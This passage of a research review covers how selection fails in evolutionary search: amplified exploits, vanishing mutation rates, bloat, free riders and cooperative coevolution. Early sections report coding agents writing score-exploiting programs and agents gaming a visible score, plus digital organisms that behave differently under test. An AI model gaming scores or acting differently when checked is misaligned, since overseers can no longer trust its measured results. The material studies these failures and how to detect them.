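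Language models are another possible source of exploits, because the model that writes the candidates may produce them before selection acts. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tested this on circle packing with agents that could read and edit files in their workspace. A second agent reviewed each candidate and barred exploits from becoming parents. When a stronger model wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged 7.8% of candidates in one setup and 16.6% in another. It flagged none when a weaker model wrote them. Barred exploits leave no descendants, so unless the reviewer missed many exploits, most of the flagged programs must have been new attempts by the model rather than copies.

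Charles Ofria's experiment, also in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, comes closer to a failure of selection itself. Ofria wanted to stop self-copying digital organisms from evolving faster replication, to isolate another effect. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The replication rate later rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared.

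Varying the inputs helped only in part. Some organisms now sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their replication, which gave them a chance of passing the test and replicating faster afterwards. Ofria finally tracked replication rates along each family line and deleted any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Faster replication produced more copies without any fitness score rewarding it, and this was what Ofria wanted to prevent. A better test could hold back this pressure but not redirect it, whereas a better score had redirected selection for Sims.

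### Can selection amplify a rare exploit?

Even when the measure is at fault, repeated selection can make the damage worse. Suppose 1 candidate in a population of 1,000 contains an exploit, and selection copies it twice as often as its rivals. The ratio of exploits to rivals starts at 1 to 999 and doubles every round, so the exploit's share of the population after t rounds is 2ᵗ/(2ᵗ + 999). The share is 3% after 5 rounds, 51% after 10 and 97% after 15. About 1,285 of the 11,000 candidates in the starting population and first 10 rounds contain the exploit, compared with an expected 11 in 11,000 independent samples.

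Chance can interrupt this growth. If the number of copies each program leaves follows a Poisson distribution with an average of two, a line that starts from a single exploit dies out about one time in five.

If the designer only wants the top scorer, amplification hardly matters. A set of 11,000 independent samples almost certainly contains an exploit, and if the exploit has the highest score, the designer picks it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that picking the best of n samples can only return something the original model could already write. Whether it finds a rare exploit depends on the number of samples and how likely the model is to write one.

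Repeated selection can go further by building on partial exploits. Suppose an exploit needs two changes, each with an independent chance of 1 in 1,000. Only one fresh sample in a million has both. But if candidates with just the first change leave twice as many copies each round as those without it, about half the population has that change after ten rounds, and their descendants need only the second.

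In the runs analysed by Oved and colleagues, selection clearly amplified the transaction exploit. The exploit won only 3 of 120 runs, but in the worst of these, the top 69 programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. An exploit that won so few runs could not plausibly have been discovered independently so many times in one of them. It also displaced every honest program from the upper part of the archive in the three affected runs, which the researchers had to drop from the corrected comparison.

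They also collected 8,000 independent samples for each task. Evolution's best score on transaction scheduling was five times theirs, so few of them, if any, could have used the exploit. But this does not show that selection was needed to find it. Three affected runs among 24,000 evolved candidates suggest a discovery rate of roughly 1 in 8,000, and at that rate 8,000 independent samples would miss the exploit 37% of the time. A better experiment would count exploits in many equally large sets of evolved and independent candidates.

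Ishibashi and colleagues warn that one exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. Their own search divides the population into islands, groups of at most five programs that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. It takes 70% of its parents from the top 20% by score. If it applies this rule within each island, the top 20% of a full island is a single program, and one exploit could be the parent of 70% of the island's new programs.

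However, their results do not show the expected damage. Without the reviewer, the stronger model's best recorded score exceeded ten billion on a task where the best real answer is about 2.636. The best valid program from those runs still scored 2.63599, the same as the best result with the reviewer. Ishibashi and colleagues say that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results, but their figures show a tie in one setup and a slightly lower score with the reviewer in the other. Each condition had only two runs. Runs without the reviewer also produced about a third more programs for the same number of tokens, which may have made up for the wasted ones.

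Selection also amplifies genuine improvements, by an amount that depends on the task. An evolved candidate uses about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, because the model must also read earlier programs. Oved and colleagues found that, with equal token budgets and the exploits removed, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the triangle problem, it led by 23% to 28%. With another language model, evolution led by an average of 30% on the three engineering tasks. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared the approaches at 64 candidates per run on a telecommunications task, and evolution kept improving after independent sampling had almost stopped. On transaction scheduling, however, one exploit accounted for nearly all of evolution's apparent lead.

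Selection can favor the wrong candidates even when none of them exploits the score. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined searches for ways to combine several language model calls on competition mathematics. The selected designs scored more than 10 percentage points lower on a new test than on the validation questions, while simple majority voting dropped about 5. When the researchers evaluated the designs more often, the validation scores fell, which suggests that the searches had partly selected for luck. Retesting the top candidates on more trials helped. *DarwinX* (2026) reports a larger gap from fitting the selection tasks too closely. The score used for selection rose from 50.5% to 100%, but the system solved only 68.3% of new tasks.

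The choice of score can also reduce exploitation. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, evolved agents that improve other programs. Each agent could see a public score for its solutions, but selection used a private score on data the agent never saw. The system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate at which agents exploited the visible score fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that human engineers developed.

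The drop comes from a single run, and the selection score did not include reducing exploitation. The drop probably occurred because solutions that exploited the public score did badly on the private data, so the agents that produced them were less likely to be selected. If so, the method works only when the private score does not share the public score's flaw. A private test that also accepted 3 transactions out of 300 would have rewarded the same exploit.

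## Why do evolving populations choose mutation rates that slow their own progress?

Even when a score measures exactly what the designer wants, selection can favour the wrong value of a trait if that trait matters more to a candidate's distant descendants than to its next few copies. The best-studied example is the mutation rate, which controls how much a copy differs from its parent. The search stalls if the rate is too low, because nothing new appears, while good candidates rarely produce good offspring if it is too high. The best rate depends on the problem and changes during a run, so designers have long wanted evolution to find it.

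In *self-adaptation*, each candidate carries its own mutation rate. Its offspring inherit that rate with a small random change, and selection depends only on the candidate's score. Rates that produce good offspring are supposed to spread along with those offspring.

Most mutations that have any effect are harmful. Suppose a population of 1,000 contains two equally large lineages with the same score. One never mutates. The other mutates often, and 30% of its offspring are too damaged to reproduce. The ratio of non-mutators to mutators grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43, each generation. After 10 generations, mutators make up less than 3% of the population, and after 20, the expected number of mutators is below one. If the mutating lineage needed 50 generations to find an improvement, it would disappear first. Researchers call this shrinking of evolved mutation rates toward zero the *vanishing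 mutation rate problem*.

### Evolved rates against the best fixed rate

*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) measured how far evolved mutation rates fall below the best rate. The experiments used Avida, a digital world in which programs copy themselves. Each population had 3,600 organisms with genomes of 100 instructions, and each offspring replaced a random organism. There were 77 rewarded logic functions, and each one an organism computed doubled its speed. These rewards gave the population a goal, so its final fitness is a fair measure of how well the search went.

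The researchers first tested 15 fixed mutation rates between 0.00001 and 10 mutations per genome, running each 50 times for about 15,000 generations. Final fitness was highest at a rate of about 4.64, at which fewer than 1 offspring in 100 is an exact copy of its parent. The researchers then let the rate evolve, starting from either 10 or 0.001.

| Mutation rate | Final fitness (log₁₀, relative to the ancestor) | Equivalent number of doublings |
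|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.64 | 14.45 | 48 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 10 | 4.61 | 15 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 | 4 |

The rates that started at 10 fell to the optimum, passed it and kept falling. Those that started at 0.001 rose for a while but stayed at less than a hundredth of the optimum. Rates also ended up too low when the researchers changed the ancestor, the number of rewarded functions, the stability of the environment and the way rates mutated. This happened even when each change was up to 1.6 times more likely to raise a rate than to lower it.

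Part of the explanation is that low mutation rates give higher fitness early on. Before generation 50, the lowest fixed rate gave the highest fitness, and the optimal rate of 4.64 did so only from about generation 230. Clune and colleagues therefore ran contests between organisms that differed only in their fixed mutation rates. Organisms with no mutation drove those at the optimal rate extinct in fewer than 40 generations, in all 50 contests. Organisms with rates of 1.0 and 2.15 also won every contest, within 800 generations. The winning lineages had higher fitness at the time, but those with no mutation could never improve again.

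### Valleys between good designs

Selection does not always push the mutation rate too low. Clune and colleagues suspected that it did so because of *fitness valleys*, stretches of poor designs that separate a good design from a better one. To test this, they built a much simpler world in which a genome was a string of ten letters, each A or B, and fitness depended only on the number of Bs. Every 300 generations the environment switched between favouring Bs and penalising them, so that populations always had to adapt. They could add a valley by giving the lowest fitness to genomes with intermediate numbers of Bs.

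When there was no valley or only a narrow one, evolved rates came close to the optimum, and the populations did slightly better than those with the best fixed rate. With wider valleys, evolved rates were far below the optimum. As the valley widened, the optimal rate rose because crossing it took several mutations at once, but the evolved rate fell.

A further experiment varied only the wait for a useful mutation. In a world with a wide fitness valley, lineages with the optimal mutation rate of 0.24 competed for 300 generations against lineages with a rate of 0.06. The slower mutators took over in 24 of 250 contests. When one organism from the optimal lineage started on the far side of the valley, which removed the wait, the slower mutators never took over.

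The optimal lineage still won 149 of the 250 contests that included the wait, which seems inconsistent with evolved rates that were far too low. But Clune and colleagues point out that every change of season brings another wait, and so another chance for a slower mutator to spread. Each drop in the mutation rate also makes the next wait longer. Selection for short-term gains therefore reinforces itself, as it does when population-based training cuts the learning rate early.

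Selection can also switch mutation off completely if candidates control the code that mutates them. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, evolved tiny neural networks that wrote a program to copy and mutate their own weights. The program also contained a controller for a simple game, and fitness depended on how well the controller played. At the highest of four mutation rates, 12 of 100 populations stopped changing. In each, the networks had begun writing two extra characters that turned the rest of the mutation command into a comment, so the computer ignored it.

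This shutdown may not have made those populations worse off. Most of the others at the same mutation rate died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection removed them, and no population at any mutation rate averaged much above 60% accuracy. When exact copies were given a fitness of zero, all 80 populations died out. The underlying problem was that most mutations damaged the copying code. In another of Hintze's designs, where variation mainly affected the controller, a lineage found a perfect controller in 107 steps.

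### When self-adaptation works

Some mathematical results support self-adaptation. In *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations*, Dang and Lehre (2016) studied LeadingOnes, a standard problem where a string of 0s and 1s scores one point for each 1 before the first 0. Each candidate carried either a low mutation rate or one that was too high. They proved that the population soon consists mostly of candidates with the low rate, if candidates switch rates rarely enough.

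They also built a variant in which the search starts on a false peak and needs a high mutation rate in one region and a low rate in another. With any single rate, or a random mixture of rates, the solution time grows exponentially with the length of the string, whereas self-adaptation solves the problem efficiently. *Self-adaptation in non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms on Discrete Problems with Unknown Structure* (2020) shows that self-adapted rates also beat all fixed rates on a version of LeadingOnes in which the algorithm is not told in advance how much of the string matters.

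These proofs are compatible with the Avida results. LeadingOnes has no valleys, because there is always a single change that raises the score. The variant has a false peak, but its candidates can only have one of two fixed mutation rates, neither of which is zero, so a lineage cannot outcompete others by ceasing to mutate.

A minimum mutation rate may not be an easy fix for other problems. Kumar, Miikkulainen and Liu (2022) note in *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* that a single minimum may not work for a whole run, because a value high enough to keep the search moving early on can be too high for the fine adjustments needed at the end.

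### Judging a rate by its best result

Kumar and colleagues' own solution, *group elite selection*, takes the rates away from individual candidates and evolves them as a separate population. It scores each rate by the best result it produces in a group, which makes it a simple form of the multilevel selection discussed in the next section. Each generation has five steps:

1. The algorithm keeps the best candidate unchanged and draws the other parents at random from the top-scoring part of the population.
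2. It divides these parents into equal groups and gives each group one mutation rate.
3. It makes one mutated child from each parent, using the group's rate.
4. It compares every child with its parent. The largest improvement in the group becomes the score of that group's rate.
5. It keeps the best rate and replaces the others with altered copies of high-scoring rates. In the experiments, a copy could be anywhere from half to twice the original.

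The method needs no extra evaluations, because the algorithm has to score the children anyway. The invented numbers below show why the best change gives a different answer from the average. Each rate has a group of five children, and a positive number means the child scored higher than its parent.

| Mutation rate | Changes in score | Average change | Best change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
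| Moderate | −6, −4, −3, −1, +4 | −2 | +4 |
| High | −30, −25, −20, −18, −12 | −21 | −12 |

Zero mutation gives the best average change, but the moderate rate gives the best single change. The best single change is the more suitable measure for the search, because selection will discard the four damaged children and build on the one that improved. A very high rate does worse on both measures.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that, when the candidates are on a slope, a mutation rate slightly above zero is always better than zero under their measure. For very small mutations, any smooth function is close to a straight line, so gains and losses are equally likely and the average change is zero. But the best of several random changes is still a gain on average, and its size grows in proportion to the mutation rate. For a group of ten, the expected best change is about 1.54 times the typical size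 of a change.

The proof does not cover a population on a local peak, where every small change is harmful, and this situation caused the trouble in Avida. On such a peak, the method depends on a group containing at least one mutation that jumps the valley of lower fitness. If one mutation in 100 does so, a group of ten contains one about 10% of the time, and a group of 100 about 63% of the time.

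The main experiments used mathematical test functions, with 101 candidates and 40 runs per setting. The table shows the final values from runs on 30-dimensional versions of the functions, starting from widely scattered points. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Ackley and Rastrigin are rugged, while Sphere is a smooth bowl.

| Method | Ackley | Rastrigin | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adaptation | 11.0 | 1108.8 | 0.0 |
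| Group elite selection | 1.0 | 150.0 | 0.0 |
| Same method, scoring rates by the average | 15.6 | 1517.0 | 500.6 |
| Best fixed rate, found by trying ten | 2.7 | 210.4 | 2.1 |

Replacing the best change with the average change ruined the method, so the choice of measure matters. But the comparison is weaker evidence about why self-adaptation fails. Kumar and colleagues link self-adaptation to the average, yet self-adaptation solved Sphere perfectly while the averaging version did badly. A likely reason is that self-adaptation also gives some credit for rare large gains, because a child that improves greatly is selected along with its mutation rate.

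Group elite selection did worse than an old rule of thumb when evolving networks to classify images. The rule doubles the mutation rate if more than a fifth of mutations help and halves it otherwise. Group elite selection also failed on a control task where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, probably because most attempts earned no reward and so gave no information about the rates.

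### Later tests on evolving programs

Ni and Spector (2024), in *Effective Adaptive Mutation Rates for Program Synthesis*, checked the two measures on runs that evolved computer programs. They made extra children at five different mutation rates in every generation, only to measure the effects. The average change was negative for all five rates, on every problem and at every stage, so a rule based on averages would have chosen no mutation. Higher rates looked better early in a run and lower ones later when judged by the best change in 100 children.

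They then tested their own method, which sorts mutation rates into overlapping ranges and scores each range by the best improvement among its last 100 mutations. They compared it with self-adaptation and with a fixed rate of 0.1, which earlier work had found good for many problems. The table gives the total number of successful runs for each type of problem.

| Method | Writing short programs (300 runs) | Finding formulas (400 runs) |
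|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 0.1 | 137 | 290 |
| Best of the last 100 mutations | 130 | 260 |
| Group elite selection | Not tested | 151 |
| Self-adaptation | 71 | 141 |

Self-adapted rates shrank toward zero again. Group elite selection had the opposite problem in the search for formulas, where its rates kept rising. Ni and Spector suggest that very high rates all amount to writing a program at random, so the method could not select between them and its rates stayed very high. Group elite selection also did slightly worse than self-adaptation on a 100-dimensional Ackley function, with groups of ten.

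Scoring by the best change therefore keeps mutation rates from vanishing, but it does not reliably find a good rate. The fixed rate had the most successes in both columns, which fits Clune and colleagues' prediction that high fixed rates will often beat self-adaptive ones on complex problems. However, Ni and Spector's method beat the fixed rate on three of the six programming problems, and a designer facing a new kind of problem may not have a well-tested rate to start from.

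### Programs that grow without improving

A program that cannot change its mutation rate can still reduce the harm from mutations by carrying code that does nothing. *Genetic programming* evolves programs of varying length, often represented as trees of operations. Its populations tend to accumulate inert code, such as an instruction to add y − y to the result. Researchers call this growth *bloat*.

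The protective explanation is that inert code makes a random change less likely to hit working code. Suppose a program has 10 working instructions, and copying changes one instruction at random. If the program contains nothing else, every copy has a change in its working code. With 90 inert instructions added, only one copy in ten does. The longer program gets the same score, but more of its offspring keep that score. The same reasoning applies to *crossover*, which replaces a branch of one program tree with a branch from another. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) explains that large inert sections offer more places where a swap does no harm.

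Stevenson (2023), in *The Struggle for Existence*, tested this idea with simulated foragers controlled by short evolved programs. In one setting, the foragers died after running only their first few instructions, so any later code was inert. Each copy of a program received at most one mutation, which could land anywhere in the program. The two-instruction program XM, which means "reproduce, then move", dominated at first. After 20,000 generations, longer programs had replaced it, although they ran the same code.

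Stevenson then applied the chance of mutation to each instruction separately. The working instructions now faced the same risk in a long program as in a short one, and the advantage of longer programs disappeared. This is strong evidence that protection alone can cause bloat. But the system was small and had no crossover, so the result does not show how much protection contributes elsewhere.

Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, review several rival explanations:

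- *Hitchhiking.* Useless code that happens to sit next to useful code spreads with it. Walter Tackett found that growth was proportional to the strength of selection and stopped when selection ignored fitness.
- *More long programs than short ones.* Any behaviour can be written in many more long ways than short ones. Once improvements become rare, the search wanders among programs with equal scores, and most of these are long. This fits the finding that, beyond a certain length, the spread of fitness values hardly changes as programs get longer.
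- *Crossover produces too many tiny programs.* William Langdon's co-author Riccardo Poli and Stephen Dignum showed, in theory and experiment, that repeated swapping creates many very short programs. If these are too short to do well, selection removes them and the average length rises.

Another theory, *removal bias*, attributes program growth to the position of inert code. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) notes that this code tends to lie in small branches near the bottom of the tree. Replacing such a branch does no harm, and the new branch is usually larger, so the surviving offspring grow.

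Tackett's result shows that selection is necessary for growth, but all of these explanations involve selection, so the result does not distinguish between them. They can also operate together. Only protection and removal bias depend on inert code making offspring safer, and tests like Stevenson's change to the mutation procedure can isolate that effect.

Bloat uses up memory and computing time, and Banzhaf and Bakurov point out that a program which is hard to damage is also hard to improve. But *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* reports that earlier experiments found that pruning the inert code in every generation significantly reduced performance, supposedly because it had been protecting useful code from crossover. The removal test can therefore mislead here. Inert code seems to contribute nothing because a finished program works the same without it,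 but removing it during the search can make the final result worse.

The usual remedies limit the size or depth of programs, simplify them during the run, or build a preference for short programs into selection. A *double tournament* selects first for fitness and then for size. *Lexicographic parsimony pressure* prefers the smaller of two programs only when their scores are equal. Even this mild preference can do harm. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) constructs a problem in which a program must gain several elements before its score rises. Until then, each addition only makes the program longer, so the tie-break keeps removing the steps that lead to the improvement. Simplifying only the finished program avoids this risk but saves no computing time during the search.

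Programs also grow when a language model writes the changes. In *LLM-Meta-SR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that average code length kept rising while the best score levelled off, and added a length control to their system. In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein and Kotthoff (2025) found that models tend to write more complex code when prompted repeatedly, and that the extra complexity sometimes hurts performance. This growth may have a different cause from bloat in older systems, because the model may tend to add code when asked for an improvement. Running the same model with parents chosen at random would show how much of the growth comes from selection.

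## When do selfish members or subpopulations spread at the population's expense?

Group elite selection scores a mutation rate by what a whole group achieves. Most populations have no such scoring, so a trait can raise a member's own share while lowering the output of everyone around it. For example, some bacteria release molecules that gather iron, and any cell nearby can use them. Free riders, the cells that use the molecules without making them, grow faster. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a dilemma in which free riders crowd out the producers and eventually suffer as well.

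Cooperators can still spread if groups compete too. Suppose there are two groups of 100 members, with 80 cooperators in group A, 20 in group B, and defectors making up the rest. In a group where a share p of the members cooperate, each defector leaves 2 + 5p offspring and each cooperator leaves 1 + 5p. Replacing one defector with a cooperator adds five offspring, spread over all the group's members, but the cooperator gives up one of its own, so the group gains four.

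| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 5 | 2 | |
| Offspring per defector | 6 | 3 | |
| Cooperators after | 400 of 520 (77%) | 40 of 280 (14%) | 440 of 800 (55%) |

Cooperators lose ground inside both groups but gain ground overall, because the group with more of them grows almost twice as fast.

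### The Price equation

George Price published an equation in the early 1970s that separates these two effects. In its two-level form, it reads:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(Wᵢ, Zᵢ) + E[Covᵢ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)]

- zᵢⱼ is the trait of member j in group i. Here it is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector.
- Zᵢ is the average trait in group i, which is its share of cooperators. z̄ is the average over the whole population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average after one round.
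- wᵢⱼ is the number of offspring that member j of group i leaves. Wᵢ is the average for group i, and w̄ is the average for the population.
- Cov(Wᵢ, Zᵢ) is the covariance between groups. It is positive if groups with more cooperators leave more offspring per member.
- Covᵢ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ) is the covariance among the members of group i. It is negative if cooperators leave fewer offspring than their neighbours.
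- E is the average over groups, with larger groups counting for more.

To find a covariance, we multiply each item's distance from the average on one measure by its distance on the other, and average the products. Group A averages 5.2 offspring and group B 2.8, so each is 1.2 from the population average of 4. Their cooperator shares are each 0.3 from the average of 0.5. The covariance between groups is therefore 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. The covariance within each group is −0.16. Adding the two and dividing by w̄ = 4 gives 0.20 / 4 = 0.05, so the cooperators' share of the population rises from 50% to 55%.

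This form assumes that offspring inherit their parent's trait exactly. If they don't, the equation needs another term for changes such as mutation.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, defends the equation against critics who call it a tautology. He agrees that it is an identity but argues that it is useful because it separates change due to selection from all other change. We cannot use it to follow a population over many rounds without also specifying how the groups change.

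The covariance between groups can be positive even when groups have no effect on their members. Suppose some members leave more offspring without helping or harming anyone, and one group happens to contain more of them. That group will grow faster, although its members would have done equally well in any other group. Contextual analysis, which Frank treats as an extension of the Price equation, can distinguish this case from one in which the group affects its members' fitness, because it estimates the effects of several traits on fitness at once. In the cooperator example, a member's own cooperation has an effect of −1 and the group's share of cooperators has an effect of +5. For the fast breeders, the group's effect would be zero.

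### If the groups never re-form

The cooperators' gain in the example is temporary. The table continues the example under the same rules, with both groups growing freely and nobody moving between them.

| Round | Cooperators in group A | Cooperators overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 77% | 55% |
| 3 | 69% | 62% |
| 5 | 60% | 58% |
| 7 | 49% | 48% |
| 10 | 29% | 29% |
| 15 | 4% | 4% |

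By round 5, group A makes up 97% of the population, so competition between groups has almost stopped favouring cooperators. Defectors keep increasing their share of group A, and its output falls from 5.2 offspring per member toward 2.

Regrouping does not help cooperators if it mixes everyone at random into new groups of 100. Each group would be about half cooperators, and the cooperators' share would fall from 50% to about 44% in one round. Each cooperator gives up one offspring to create a benefit of five, which its group shares equally. With random groups, cooperators therefore gain only if a group has fewer than five members, because only then does a cooperator get back more than the one offspring it gave up.

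Real groups can keep differing if each one starts from a few founders. Cremer and colleagues note that bacterial communities can start from a few cells, or even one, and grow to billions. Experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* broadly confirmed that the overall share of cooperators can rise for a while as such groups grow. Cremer and colleagues' models suggest that a life cycle that repeatedly founds new groups can sustain cooperation.

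*Fitness Landscapes and Evolution* (Peliti, 1995) describes a model in which groups that grow too large split, with their members divided at random. Unselfish members lose a fraction r of their fitness, and everyone in a group gains a fraction c if enough of its members are unselfish. Unselfish genes survive if c is large enough compared with r, and they disappear abruptly below a cutoff that depends on group size. Even when they survive, their share tends to fall inside each group, but the random division keeps producing new groups with a high share, and those groups grow fastest.

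### How large can a group be?

Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko (2020), in *A scaling law of multilevel evolution*, worked out how group size and mutation affect this balance. They simulated 500,000 replicators, which could represent molecules, cells or animals. The replicators lived in groups that split randomly in two when they exceeded N members, and none moved between groups. Each replicator inherited a degree of altruism, which changed slightly with probability m in each generation. More altruistic replicators had fewer offspring than their neighbours but raised their group's output.

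When selection is weak, average altruism changes by about sₐvₐ − s_w v_w per generation, where vₐ is the variance in altruism between groups, v_w is the average variance within groups, and sₐ and s_w are the strengths of selection at those two levels. Selfish members spread when s_w v_w is larger than sₐvₐ.

Takeuchi and colleagues found that the two products balance when N × m^α is constant, where the exponent α depends on the trait and the strength of selection. Selfishness spreads when N × m^α is above that constant. The table shows how the largest group size that still favours altruism changes if the mutation rate quadruples.

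| Exponent α | Where it applies | Largest safe group |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Altruism varies by degree, extremely weak selection | Unchanged |
| About 1/3 | Altruism varies by degree, somewhat stronger selection | Falls to 63% |
| About 1/2 | Earlier simulations of primitive cells | Falls to 50% |
| Near 1 | Altruism is all or nothing, very weak selection | Falls to 25% |

For all-or-nothing altruism, an older formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura predicts that selection between groups balances selection within them at a typical group size of about sₐ/(4 s_w m), where sₐ and s_w are the strengths of selection between and within groups and m is the mutation rate. If selection is equally strong at both levels, the balance falls at 250 members for a mutation rate of 1 in 1,000, but only 25 for a rate of 1 in 100. Mutation has this large effect because it switches members between two states,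 which pushes every group toward an even mix and reduces the variation that selection between groups can act on. When altruism varies by degree, mutation is not biased in either direction and adds variation both within and between groups.

Group size matters partly because large groups receive more mutations. *The origin of a primordial genome through spontaneous symmetry breaking* describes primitive cells that contain replicating molecules. Selection between cells prevailed when the size setting was 650 or less, and selection between molecules prevailed at 8,000 or more. The paper attributes this to small cells receiving fewer mutations and differing more from one another by chance. A model by Takeuchi and colleagues supported only part of this explanation when selection was weak. Larger groups had more variation inside them, but the variation between groups did not change with group size,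 as long as each group was small compared with the population.

The balance can also fail to settle. *Evolutionarily stable disequilibrium* describes an earlier model of primitive cells, in which a lineage of cells grows and divides while its molecules become more selfish, and then shrinks. When the lineage is very small, chance occasionally restores a high level of altruism, and the lineage starts growing again. Takeuchi and colleagues saw the same cycle under strong selection, where their formulas became inaccurate.

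The law suggests that a designer who selects whole groups should keep them small and limit mutation. But search on a difficult problem may need a higher mutation rate than evolution would produce. The law describes only short-term change, and Takeuchi and colleagues leave testing it outside their models to future experiments. If groups never compete, keeping them small and limiting mutation won't protect the population from selfish members.

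### Choosing birds by what they do to their neighbours

Animal breeding provides real cases with an outer objective, because a breeder wants something from the whole flock. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed each family of laying hens in a shared cage and kept or rejected the family as a unit. Yearly mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. The comparison line was unselected and lived in single cages, so this result does not show what selecting hens individually would have done.

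*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports a direct comparison of two lines of Japanese quail, both bred for higher weight at six weeks with restricted access to food. Breeders selected the first line only for the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight, and the second for that effect plus the effect on its cage mates. After 23 cycles of selection, the second line had gained about 0.52 grams per hatch, give or take 0.25. The first line had gained no weight, and its deaths had risen by about 0.32 per hatch.

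This is a measured case of drift. Birds with genes that increased their own growth left more descendants, but the line as a whole did not get heavier, because selection also made the birds worse for their cage mates and this cancelled the direct gains. The allocation rule caused the failure by leaving out each bird's effect on its cage mates.

Changing who lives together can fix the problem even if the selection procedure stays the same. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* describes quail housed in cages of 16, grouped either with half-siblings or at random. Selection for weight had roughly ten times the effect in the family cages, and its effect in the random cages was indistinguishable from zero. Deaths from fighting and cannibalism were 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the random ones. In a family cage, a bird that harms its cage mates harms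 relatives that carry many of the same genes.

### Parasites in Tierra

The most famous free riders in software appeared in Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Tierra had no fitness function. Ray started it with a self-copying program of 80 instructions. Programs could not overwrite one another, but they could run instructions stored in a neighbour's memory.

Some programs soon evolved into parasites of about 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying themselves. They searched nearby memory for another program's copying code and used that instead. They took less time to copy because they were shorter than their hosts, but they could not reproduce without a host nearby. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and others captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves.

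The parasites in Tierra spread by using other programs' code, which shows how easily free riding can arise when parts can use one another's work. But Tierra is weak evidence of drift, because it selected for short programs that copied quickly, as the parasites did, and had no outer objective to measure their contribution against.

A test would need a task that the designer wanted the whole population to solve, and otherwise identical runs with and without parasites. Parasites might displace useful programs, or they might help their hosts find better solutions by forcing them to change.

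### Components that suit too many partners

Engineered search does have an outer objective, and one kind, *cooperative coevolution*, has a well-studied failure that involves no cheating. Cooperative coevolution divides a problem into smaller ones and runs a separate evolutionary algorithm on each, as Bull and Liu (2023) explain in *On Cooperative Coevolution and Global Crossover*. A designer might evolve robot arms in one population and grippers in another. An arm can't do the job alone, so the algorithm attaches it to grippers from the other population and scores the pairs. Potter and De Jong reported encouraging results from this approach in *A Cooperative Coevolutionary Approach to Function Optimization* and proposed using it to evolve complex structures such as neural networks.

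The trouble starts when an arm's fitness is its average score with many grippers. In this invented example, each number is the score of one pair:

| | Gripper 1 | Gripper 2 | Gripper 3 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Arm 2 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Arm 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The best team is arm 1 with gripper 1, but arm 2 has the highest average score. If all designs start out equally common and are copied in proportion to their average scores, arm 2 grows from 33% to 42% of the arm population in one round and to 49% in the next. Gripper 2 spreads in the same way, which raises arm 2's average further. The search settles on a team that scores 7 instead of 10.

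*Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* describes the winners as jacks-of-all-trades, which do reasonably well with an average partner but are not the best with the ideal one. R. Paul Wiegand, whose dissertation was *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2003), named this failure *relative overgeneralization*. It resembles the overgeneral rules of early classifier systems, except that the average here is over partners instead of situations.

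Parts that belong in no good team can determine which team the search finds. Without arm 3 and gripper 3, arm 1 would average 6 and arm 2 only 4.5, and the search would find the best team. Testing a component by replacing it alone is also misleading. Once gripper 2 has taken over, replacing arm 2 with arm 1 cuts the team's score from 7 to 2, so arm 2 looks indispensable. The better team appears only if arm 1 and gripper 1 replace arm 2 and gripper 2 together.

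Whether this counts as drift depends on what the designer wants. If the arm has to work with grippers from other manufacturers, it should do well on average, so arm 2 is the right choice. But if the designer only wants the best single robot, selecting parts by their average performance copies the wrong ones.

The simplest published remedy for that designer is to score each component by its best result with any partner. Arm 1 then scores 10, arm 2 scores 7, and the search moves toward the best team. This works only if arm 1 is tested with gripper 1. If gripper 1 makes up a third of its population, five random partners include it 87% of the time. If it has fallen to 5%, they include it 23% of the time. Taking the best result can also reward luck when scores are noisy.

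Several remedies try to keep good partners in view:

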